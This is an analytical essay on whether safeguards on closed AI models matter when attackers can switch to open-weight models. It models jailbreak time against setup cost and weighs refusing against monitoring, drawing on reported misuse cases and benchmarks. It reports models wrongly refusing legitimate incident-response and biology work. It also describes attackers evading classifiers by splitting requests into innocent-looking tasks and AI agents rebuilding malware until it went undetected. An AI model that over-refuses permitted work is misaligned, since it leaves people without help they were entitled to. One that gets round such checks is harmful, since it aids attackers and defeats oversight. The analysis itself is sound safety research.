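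Records of actual attacks don't show whether blocked attackers switch to open models. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use technology, had recorded more than 30 cases in which AI gave practical help with a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and over 70 deaths, but the totals don't separate open models from closed ones. Arrests and prosecutions also reflect what people were doing months or years earlier, before the strongest open-weight models existed. Cisco Talos claimed that state-sponsored hackers moved to models they ran themselves, which may well be right, but it gave no figures. Criminals have an obvious reason to use open-weight models, but the public evidence doesn't show how many do.

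### How many other models comply

An attacker may not need a model stripped of its safeguards to get around a refusal. Tech Against Terrorism tested this in a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026. It put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded almost 2,500 answers. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse in its catalogue.

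Each test was one question and one answer, with no jailbreak and no second attempt. The testers made each request in three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and with a harmless purpose such as research. To measure uplift, they compared the answers with what a competent person could collect from the web in a similar amount of time.

About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what the web search provided. Models refused outright in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it. They answered 17% of requests when the stated purpose was to cause harm, and 42% of otherwise identical requests when the stated purpose was research.

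The models also refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about matters such as planning an operation and avoiding detection. Attackers would therefore often have got an answer without switching models, by giving a different reason for the request or asking about a less obviously dangerous part of the plan.

Two of the models were copies whose safeguards other people had removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Among the others, openness was a poor predictor of safety. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked as the safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind.

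These results weaken the case for any one company's refusals, since a blocked attacker has many other models to try. They also weaken the claim that open weights are what makes refusals futile, because some of the alternatives are ordinary models whose developers could have trained them to refuse more often. But the pilot tested only four closed models, so it can't support firm conclusions about closed models as a group.

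A model that answers may still not give useful help. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what was publicly available online, and nine gave accurate practical instructions at least once. These figures don't measure how often an attacker would get such an answer. But the tests were easier to resist than real misuse, because a real user can keep rephrasing a question.

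Tech Against Terrorism expects open-weight models stripped of their safeguards to appeal to terrorists. Sceptics argue that AI will not transform terrorism because terrorists usually choose technology that is cheap, simple, accessible and easy to adapt. The organisation replies that a stripped model on private hardware has all of these qualities and leaves no account for a provider to close. This is a sound reason to expect some switching in future, but terrorist groups adopt new tools slowly, so it does not show that they have begun to switch.

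### The ceiling that an open alternative sets

An open-weight model limits how much a stronger safeguard on a closed model can achieve. Suppose an attacker needs 40 hours to find a working jailbreak for a closed model, but only 10 to set up an equally useful open-weight model. The attacker will choose the open model. If the company improves its safeguards so that a jailbreak takes 400 hours, the attacker still spends 10 hours on the open model, so the improvement doesn't deter them any further.

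More generally, suppose a jailbreak takes J hours and setting up the open model takes K hours. If the two models are equally useful, the attacker needs only the smaller of J and K, and safeguards can raise that to at most K.

The ceiling is higher if the closed model is better. Let D be the number of extra hours an attacker would be willing to spend to get the closed model's help instead of the open one's. The attacker will use a jailbreak as long as J is less than K + D. If K is 10 and D is 100, the ceiling rises from 10 hours to 110.

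| Hours needed for a jailbreak | If the open model is equally useful | If the closed model's advantage is worth 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Uses the jailbreak | Uses the jailbreak |
| 40 | Spends 10 hours on the open model | Uses the jailbreak |
| 400 | Spends 10 hours on the open model | Spends 10 hours on the open model and gets weaker help |

Increasing the time a jailbreak takes from 40 hours to 400 is useless if open and closed models are equally capable, because attackers can switch to an open model and lose nothing. If the closed model is more capable, the same increase pushes them onto a weaker tool, which is what supporters of safeguards want. The capability gap shrinks as open models catch up and can grow again with each new closed model.

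Safeguards on closed models have recently become strong enough that the time needed to set up an open model could limit how much they delay an attacker. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025 by having experts look for a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of biological requests. The experts needed 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. If an equally useful open model took ten hours to set up, jailbreaking the later model would still be faster, so the attacker would face the full increase. But if the jailbreak time rose another tenfold, to 70 hours, the attacker could switch to the open model and lose only about three more hours.

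K also varies from person to person. AISI measured how long specialists took, and expects that a novice would need far longer. Financial Times reporters removed the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, so the ceiling is very low for tasks that model can do. For a task that only the largest open-weight models can do, K includes finding and paying for a data centre's worth of chips, unless someone sells access to a copy with the safeguards removed.

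The comparison also depends on how often the attacker needs help. A downloaded model keeps working, whereas a company can block a jailbreak it learns of, forcing the attacker to find another. If a fraudster spends 10 hours setting up an open model and uses it for 20 frauds, the setup averages half an hour per fraud, so a jailbreak that takes an hour each time would be the worse option.

Once a company's safeguards have reached the ceiling, making them harder to defeat does little more to deny attackers help. But the ceiling can still move. If websites stopped hosting stripped models, or businesses checked customers' identities before renting out such models, K would increase for everyone who can't run one alone. Safeguards on closed models that were pointless when K was 10 minutes could then prevent some harm again.

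### Impulsive, opportunistic and determined attackers

Hours of effort deter some attackers more than others. Impulsive attackers act on anger or despair that may pass, so an obstacle can work just by delaying them. A teenager who wants to hurt a classmate tonight, for example, may change their mind before an open-weight model finishes downloading. The fall in suicides after the gas supply changed suggests how large this effect can be.

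Opportunistic attackers pursue what they want, usually money, only if it is easy to get. Many customers of the denial-of-service sites seem to have been opportunists, since the number of attacks fell when familiar sites disappeared and recovered when buying an attack became easy again. Obstacles deter such attackers only while the alternative remains inconvenient. They might never remove a model's safeguards themselves, but could well pay for a model whose safeguards someone else had removed.

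Determined attackers will pursue a goal for months, and some have money and staff. The people behind the relay platform were determined in this sense, whatever their customers intended. Setting up a model would be a small part of such a project, whether it took ten hours or even several weeks.

How much harm safeguards prevent therefore depends on which attackers can cause it. Suppose safeguards block 100 people. Some switch to an equally useful open-weight model, and the rest give up. The numbers are invented, and the last two columns give the chance that someone who switches will succeed at a simple fraud or at a complex attack.

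| Attackers | Blocked | Switch | Chance of success at a simple fraud | Chance of success at a complex attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | 30 | 3 | 50% | 0% |
| Opportunistic | 50 | 20 | 50% | 1% |
| Determined | 20 | 19 | 50% | 10% |

Without safeguards, the 100 people would commit 50 successful frauds. With safeguards, 42 people carry on and commit 21, which is 58% fewer. For the complex attack, safeguards reduce the expected number of successes by only 16%, from 2.5 to 2.1. The same 58 people give up, but hardly any of them would have completed the complex attack.

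Biological weapons are probably closer to the complex attack. Someone who gives up when a chatbot refuses was unlikely to finish the laboratory work anyway. The inconvenience of switching to an open model therefore does least to prevent the harm that governments most want to prevent. Critics of safeguards are right about this if an open-weight model gives determined attackers the same help.

However, a gap in capability can protect people from attackers who are too determined for friction to stop. Many of them would fail for lack of skill, and for them the quality of the model's help matters more than the time it takes to get it. If the open-weight model in the example gave everyone only half the chance of completing the complex attack, the expected number of successes would fall to about one, and safeguards would prevent 58% of these attacks as well.

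Causing serious damage may also take less determination than it used to. Anthropic reports that individuals using AI have run hacking campaigns against many victims at once, which would have needed several skilled people a year earlier. If a model can do most of the work in an evening, an impulsive or opportunistic person could cause harm that used to take a committed team. A refusal that only delays such a person until the next day would then prevent serious harm. Such delays are more useful against hacking than against biological attacks, which still require laboratory work after the model has answered.

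## What providers gain by detecting misuse and banning accounts

A provider can use what it learns about its customers to close attackers' accounts, warn the people they are attacking, and inform governments and other AI companies. This contradicts the last premise of the futility argument, that safeguards on a closed model only deny attackers its capability.

The most detailed public evidence is Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud and weapons work. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so they are a poor guide to typical misuse or to how much of it the company catches.

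### What a provider can see

A single request often shows no sign of the crime it is part of. One Chinese app studio used Claude to hold conversations on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as entirely human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented characters, which had chatted with at least 25,000 people. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and showed neither the deception nor the payments, so a classifier that judged one exchange at a time would have had little evidence of misuse.

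A provider can also connect accounts that look unrelated. Two Iranian units shared no staff or code, but both were building tools for the same surveillance system, which kept files on people's beliefs and social media accounts. Anthropic linked the two and banned all 16 of the units' accounts.

AI companies can detect some operations before anyone else can. A social media site usually discovers a propaganda campaign once the posts are circulating, whereas the AI company may see people choosing targets and writing drafts. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites, with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, to a French advertising agency, and removed the agency's account before the sites had built a real audience. They might never have built one anyway, because Anthropic also found that most such campaigns attract little genuine interest.

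When attackers use several AI services, each provider sees only part of their activity. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), which summarises a Google report, describes a Chinese espionage group that used a switching program to send requests to Claude, Google's Gemini or OpenAI's Codex. Providers can fill in the gaps by sharing what they find. Anthropic found a batch of fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics after a tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on OpenAI's own service. If attackers run one of the models on their own computer, no provider has a record of that part of the activity to share.

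### Russian spies and data thieves

Anthropic uses the label GTG-20006 for a Russian espionage operation that it linked to Midnight Blizzard, a state hacking group. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used Claude at every stage. Its AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Defenders normally slow attackers by learning to recognise their tools, and this workflow removed much of that advantage.

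By the time Anthropic disrupted the operation, the spies had copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts, the complete development software for a drone's vision system, and mail records from at least eight organisations. They had also taken more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Closing the accounts recovered none of this data and could only make the next theft harder, though nobody outside the group knows by how much. The spies had written their methods down as reusable instructions, which they could give to another model, though a weaker one might follow them less reliably.

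The second large case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched the code for passwords and keys that programmers had left in it. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its business customers. That affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. These tokens let whoever holds them into an account without a password. AI agents did nearly all the work.

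Anthropic banned the accounts it had connected to the affiliates and contacted the authorities, other companies and the victims. The warnings may have helped more than the bans. A stolen token can keep working until its owner cancels it, and an owner who doesn't know about the theft has no reason to do so. Once cancelled, the token is useless to the thief, whichever model the thief uses next. The futility argument's last premise is false here, because the benefit doesn't come from denying anyone a capability.

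The size of the benefit is unclear because Anthropic did not publish how many victims it warned, how quickly it reached them or what they did afterwards. Speed is important because the affiliates went from first access to bulk theft at one software company in only hours. A warning that arrives a week later can stop further intrusions but is too late to prevent the first.

### What a ban leaves behind

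A ban takes away future help, so its effect depends on how much help the attacker still needs. This varied widely across four of Anthropic's cases.

| Operation | Progress before the ban | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf | A pilot, with no sign of use against real targets | Any code and plans the company had kept |
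| GTG-20006, the Russian espionage operation | Thefts from several governments and companies | The stolen data and the written methods |
| Guided-weapons group in northern Yemen | A rocket test that appears to have failed | Simulation software that works without Claude |
| Surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service | A system covering about 25 million SIM cards | The whole system, which the agency runs itself |

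The Yemen group went back to Claude within hours of its failed launch to ask what had gone wrong, so it apparently still needed Claude's help, and losing access probably slowed it down. In Mali, a single consultant had used Claude to do the work of a team of engineers, but the finished system relied on AI models running on local machines. Banning the consultant therefore stopped further development with Claude but had no effect on the people under surveillance.

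The Mali case also shows that attackers can divide the work between closed and open models. They can use a closed model for the difficult job of building a tool, then run the tool on an open model, which nobody can withdraw. The closed model's provider therefore has to catch them while they are building the tool.

### The bird flu researcher

Providers have more time to catch misuse in biology, because laboratory work takes months, but it is much harder to tell from a conversation whether anything is wrong. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered a researcher who was using Claude to plan experiments on highly pathogenic bird flu. The experiments involved introducing mutations associated with adaptation to mammals and airborne spread, and testing the results in animals. About half of the confirmed human cases of such viruses have been fatal, though the viruses don't yet spread efficiently between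 people.

The researcher worked from a region where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude and hid this by connecting through a server in the United States. Classifiers on the stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used only two of the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5, exchanging thousands of messages with them over several weeks. Anthropic judged that the models had mostly given clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that a stronger model would have provided substantially more uplift.

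In this case, refusing requests and monitoring use complemented each other. The classifiers limited the help the researcher got, and because the researcher settled for weaker models instead of leaving, Anthropic learned that a laboratory apparently had both the skills and the virus samples for such work. If every model had refused, the researcher might have switched to an open-weight one, and Anthropic would then have learned much less. But Anthropic did not plan this. It had put lighter safeguards on its older models because it considered them too weak to be dangerous.

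Anthropic's findings were also ambiguous. The same experiments could help scientists recognise a natural pandemic strain early, and the company did not claim the researcher meant any harm. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called such cases "incredibly nuanced" in an interview quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Even the user may not know the purpose of the work. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed their research was basic or defensive.

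Other cases got past the classifiers altogether. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for a customer of an unauthorised reseller. The application was about how relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system. It proposed to weaken the virus by deleting a gene, so the classifiers let it through, although knowing which gene matters could also help someone who wanted to preserve or enhance its function. The classifiers also did little to stop two researchers who were redesigning venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep known weapons away from novices, not to judge new compounds that might become medicines.

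One of the toxin researchers asked Claude to keep the identities of the substances vague in official progress reports. That request proves nothing, but clues like it emerge only when someone reads several conversations together. Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from places it doesn't serve, which it could do without proving what they intended. The company concluded that providers should offer advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

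### The strongest models

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, the most capable it had. Across all seven kinds of misuse in the report, only one operation, a case of distillation, used either model. The others used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus.

This is what supporters of safeguards would hope to see, since open-weight models can't yet replace the strongest closed models. Anthropic credits the safeguards on Mythos with greatly reducing its ability to carry out harmful hacking tasks. But few people could have misused Mythos, because Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations and announced Mythos Preview four months into the period the report covers. Some misuse may also have gone undetected. The result is encouraging about safeguards and restricted access combined, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

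Safeguards on the strongest models mainly keep capabilities from attackers. On Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, attackers obtained plenty of help, and most of what Anthropic achieved came from catching them afterwards. By mid-2026, the best open-weight models roughly matched versions of Opus from late 2025 or early 2026 at hacking, so many of these attackers could have found comparable help elsewhere. Detection may therefore account for most of the value of safeguards on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

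### What OpenAI and Google have found

OpenAI's reports support the claim that providers see things other investigators can't. In October 2026 it banned accounts belonging to a Russian influence operation in Latin America, which had set up a fake research centre under an invented persona called Mia Clark. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them create the propaganda itself. A propaganda classifier would have found little to block. But the internal reports described the fake centre, whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

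OpenAI shared its findings with the authorities, but the operation had already reached five on OpenAI's six-point scale of impact, the highest rating for any campaign it has disrupted, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. An Iranian operation that OpenAI banned at the same time had placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists.

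Private records can also mislead a provider, because what criminals tell their bosses may differ from what they have achieved. The Iranian operators used misleading calculations in their reports to exaggerate their success. Earlier in the year, OpenAI found a romance scam in Indonesia whose members claimed to be making thousands of dollars a day, but it could not verify the figure, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026).

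Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes PROMPTSPY, malicious software for Android phones that sent a description of the victim's screen to Gemini and received instructions on what to tap. Because the malware needed Gemini each time it did this, Google had an unusually direct way to interrupt it, by disabling the accounts and other resources behind it. If the attackers had used an open-weight model on their own server, Google could not have cut off their access to the model. However, the attackers had built in a way to send new Gemini access keys to phones they had already infected.

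The same Google report shows that a company can detect AI-assisted crime without hosting the model involved. Google's investigators found criminals planning a mass attack that used a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Their code looked as if an AI model had written it, but Google did not believe the model was Gemini. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, which may have prevented the attack. Some detection would therefore continue even if every attacker used an open-weight model, although investigators would have to work from the traces of attacks instead of from the planning.

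### How attackers get back in

Attackers with stolen API keys are hard to shut out because the provider has to cancel an honest customer's access to stop them. Anthropic found that ShinyHunters affiliates had used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Criminals also sell such keys. *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, a Hindustan Times article on Google's November 2026 report, describes an underground trade in unauthorised access to powerful models.

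Others open new accounts. The operator of the relay platform for life scientists was back on Claude within days of its ban. Anthropic also accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to train its own models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. This weakens the case that bans can protect a closed model's lead by stopping rivals from copying it. Anthropic's experiments suggest that a model trained on collected exchanges can gain dangerous abilities even if those exchanges contain little about biology or hacking, so blocking only the dangerous answers may not help much.

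Bans still make misuse more expensive. In the September report that Help Net Security summarised, Google considered the cost of powerful computers and access to the best models one of the main obstacles for attackers who want to use AI. Someone who must keep buying keys, renting foreign servers and inventing identities pays more than an ordinary customer and risks exposure each time. A professional group can afford this more easily than a casual fraudster.

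Some attackers switch to open-weight models instead. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen*, a German account of the same report, describes a group linked to China that broke into North American research institutions to steal AI research. The group then set up open-weight models on the victims' cloud computers to get around blocks on commercial services. This is clearer evidence of switching than anything in Anthropic's report. It also shows that attackers don't need their own hardware to run a large open-weight model if they can break into someone else's. No AI company could detect this use, though the institutions or their cloud provider could still notice the intruders.

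### Checking a company's account of itself

Outsiders can confirm parts of Anthropic's report. In July 2026 Microsoft published its own findings about a technique the Russian spies used, which involved taking over hotel Wi-Fi systems. Investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, gave Anthropic a tip that led it to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and they independently confirmed who was behind it. Anthropic also published technical traces of several attacks, which defenders can compare with their own records.

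The biology cases are much harder to check. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and some of the biological agents, partly because exposure could put the scientists at risk. This is a good reason, but readers then have to trust the company's judgement about how dangerous the work was and how little its models helped. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since evidence that a company can catch weapons research on a hosted model supports its way of releasing models. Its report does include some unflattering results. For example, Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian hacker, but did less well when the hacker split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks.

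The most serious reason for caution comes from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers, but its biological classifiers did not run on this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges in that time. Outside firms had vetted these contractors, often weakly, and Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of those firms.

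The cause was a software setting meant for internal use. For eleven months, it switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have flagged suspicious exchanges for review, so the company also lost the monitoring it relies on to make up for imperfect refusals. Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, did not consider the contractors' platforms, even though the gap existed at the time.

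After discovering the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, examine every message people sent through the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which testers tried to obtain dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both peaceful and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

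Only a provider with stored conversations could do this review. A developer that discovers a fault in an open-weight model's safeguards can't check what people did with their copies. But the review relied on one of Anthropic's models to identify what mattered, and nobody outside the company has repeated it. A separate trust with some oversight of Anthropic can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web noted that the trust had not asked for one.

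Anthropic acknowledged that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar faults it didn't know about. It had already found another on the same platforms, which a few contractors had exploited to obtain a key to models outside their work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview without biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip rather than its own monitoring.

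### Refusing or watching

When a provider suspects misuse, it can refuse to help, or it can answer and keep watching until it knows who is involved. Refusing withholds the help at once, but it also alerts the attacker that something has been noticed and may send them to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. If the provider keeps answering, it can continue to watch the attacker, but its own model helps them in the meantime.

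The numerical version of the futility argument can compare the two. As before, p_c and p_o are the chances that an attempt succeeds with the closed and the open-weight model's help, and s is the share of blocked attempts that continue on the open-weight model. Suppose that monitoring stops a share m of the attempts that the provider allows, whether through a ban, a warning to the victim or an arrest. The expected number of successes per attempt is then:

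Refusing: s × p_o

Allowing and watching: p_c × (1 − m)

The following figures are invented for illustration. In each row, p_c is 0.10 and m is 0.4, so watching leaves 0.06 successes per attempt.

| Share who switch (s) | Chance of success with the open model (p_o) | Successes per attempt if the provider refuses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Watching |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.07 | Watching |
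| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Refusing |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.042 | Refusing |

When open and closed models are equally useful, refusing and monitoring do equally well if 60% of blocked attackers switch. If more switch, refusing is worse, because it moves attackers to where the provider can't see them without denying them much. In the top row, where everyone switches and loses nothing, refusals are as futile as the critics claim, and monitoring that stopped even one attempt in ten would do better. Monitoring therefore compares better as the case against refusals gets stronger, and a critic who accepts this should want providers to change their safeguards rather than abandon them.

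The comparison is too favorable to watching attackers in one respect, because it assumes they stay on the service. If a provider became known for answering dangerous questions in order to gather evidence, careful attackers would start with an open-weight model, leaving the careless ones on the service. Nobody has published an estimate of m, and a provider can't easily make one because it doesn't know about the attacks it missed.

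The value of m must also vary with the crime. A hacker can go from a stolen password to bulk theft in a few hours, which leaves little time for monitoring to work. A project to alter a virus gives the provider months to act, but the provider may not be able to tell that the project is for a weapon.

Providers can often combine refusing with watching, because a blocked request can itself prompt an investigation. The investigation of the relay platform began with a grant application that a classifier had blocked. Suppose such follow-up work stops a fifth of the attempts that move to another model. If s is 0.7 and the models are equally useful, refusing then leaves 0.056 successes per attempt (0.7 × 0.10 × 0.8), slightly fewer than allowing and watching.

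A provider may have good reason to refuse a request even when answering and watching for misuse looks better on average, because it can't take back an answer. That matters less when the harm is a stolen password, since the victim can change it and the provider can learn from the mistake. But a single failure that leads to an epidemic could outweigh every success, and a rough estimate of m is too weak a basis for taking that risk. During the eleven months without classifiers or logging, m fell to nearly zero and no one at the company noticed.

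Refusing is also clearly better when the closed model can do something that no open-weight model can, as in the bottom row of the table. A company that knowingly let its model help with an attack would also bear much more responsibility than if the attacker had gone elsewhere. Anthropic has used both approaches in biology. Its classifiers let the toxin research through by design, and the company banned the accounts later. But it launched its most capable recent models, notably Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that restrict a wide range of biological requests, including many with peaceful uses, because it could no longer be sure that such models were too weak to help with dangerous work.

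## What safeguards cost legitimate users

Safeguards on closed models block some legitimate users, so a critic can accept that they prevent some harm and still want companies to relax them. Most people who ask a model about malicious software or bird flu have lawful reasons, and wrongly refusing them delays repairs, investigations and research.

Wrong refusals can far outnumber correct ones because attackers are rare. In a hypothetical example, one security request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier blocks 99% of malicious requests and 1% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 malicious ones and 9,999 legitimate ones.

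Companies also block some requests that they believe are harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The company sets its classifiers to trigger on requests that are probably innocent, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

When an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, the closed model's safeguards prevent less harm. The number of wrong refusals stays the same, since it depends on how closely legitimate requests resemble dangerous ones. A safeguard may therefore stop being worth having within months, even if nobody changes it.

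### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-known wrong refusals came during the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's servers, collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Staff then had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events what the attacker had done, which credentials it had touched and which of its actions were decoys.

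Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with closed models through commercial APIs. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to a later Hugging Face report quoted in Fortune (2026).

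Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Running the model there also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. OpenAI, whose models had carried out the attack, confirmed that when the two companies' teams first spoke, Hugging Face was already using open models to reconstruct the attack.

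Safeguards can leave an investigator with a flagged account as well as a refused request. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model to battle*, quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that defenders can't risk a provider flagging their account during an incident. But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

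### Ng's argument from the case

Andrew Ng concluded more broadly in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that open models increase safety by making computer defence easier. In July, he wrote, a closed model carried out an attack, other closed models refused to help the victim, and an open model helped. Some makers of closed models had described the reverse, with open models as the danger and their own guarded models as the defence. Ng compared a model to a hammer, which does good or harm depending mostly on who uses it, and wanted more emphasis on responsible use than on making models safe.

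The incident supports Ng's point about defence. Shortly after relaunching Fable 5, Anthropic listed log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart among the harmless uses its classifiers are not meant to block. The refusals were therefore mistakes by the company's own standard. They came about two weeks after the relaunch, in which Anthropic added a classifier it knew would flag more harmless coding requests.

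The attack itself is weaker evidence for him. OpenAI had switched off its models' guardrails for the test, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), so we can learn little from the attack about guarded closed models. It is better evidence of what a capable model can do without safeguards, which is a reason to worry about open-weight models too. Whether open models increase safety overall also depends on how much they help attackers, which we can't determine from this incident.

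Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to switch to an open model, since hosting them is its business. A hospital with no spare hardware might have lost days. But Hugging Face had detected the attack before any model refused to help, and its disclosure gives no estimate of the time it lost to refusals.

Other defenders have reported similar problems. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes Claude Code refusing to explain part of a malicious program that targeted Claude Code's own users, though the writer reconstructed the request from memory. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks claimed that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to handle. These reports suggest that Hugging Face's experience was not isolated, but they can't show how often such refusals happen.

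### How often models refuse by mistake

Wrong refusals are rare on most subjects. In the system card, or safety report, for its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on requests covered by its general usage policy. The errors are concentrated in biology and computer security, which have the strictest classifiers.

In June 2026, an independent test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 harmless exam questions from a range of subjects to Fable 5, and the classifier blocked 43 of them (36%). The older Opus 4.8 blocked none. Fable 5 blocked every question on school biology and 73% of those on virology. With only 120 questions, the true false-positive rate for this mix of subjects could be anywhere from about 28% to 45%. The rate for ordinary users would differ, because few of them ask mainly exam questions.

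Anthropic had expected this. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August it retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now mostly get through, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still don't, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology and drug development.

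A blocked request to Fable 5 usually goes to a weaker Claude model instead, so the user still gets an answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that the safeguards diverted to it. Some of the gap may be because the diverted tasks were harder. The overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that about 15% of tasks were diverted. The disruption was much greater on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, where Fable 5's score fell from 93% to 56% and its rank from second to 94th.

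In security, newer models have sometimes refused legitimate requests more often while getting better at refusing malicious ones. Anthropic found this when it compared Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6 on hacking-related coding tests. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, wrongly refuses fewer requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic says they trigger more because it chose a wider safety margin for a model that is better at hacking.

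Companies can reduce wrong refusals on a model already in use, as Anthropic did in August, so critics are too pessimistic in assuming that these refusals will simply continue. But each stronger model may start with a wide safety margin again, and professionals in the most sensitive fields may be the last to benefit from improvements.

### Access for verified professionals

A company can also keep its safeguards for the public and relax them for people whose identity and work it has checked. By December 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three levels of access.

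| Level | Who can apply | Work it unlocks | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Two weeks, but longer during high demand |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None, because the US government takes part in each review |

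Individuals must show government photo ID, and organisations must give their registration details. A company that tests other firms' security can qualify for Red Team Access if it has a recognised accreditation. No access level permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data.

OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which controls who can use its models with the strongest hacking abilities, according to SC Media. Escape, a security company, joined both programmes in the same month. Although refusals get in the way of its own work, Escape thinks models should hesitate at requests that look the same whether they come from a defender or an attacker, such as checking whether a flaw in a program's access controls is exploitable.

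Verification would have only partly helped Hugging Face. In July, Anthropic's programme covered Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's guide. Even a two-day review is too slow for a company already under attack, so defenders have to apply in advance. Approved users may still have legitimate requests refused. They must also normally let Anthropic retain their data to watch for misuse, whereas Hugging Face valued keeping its data in-house.

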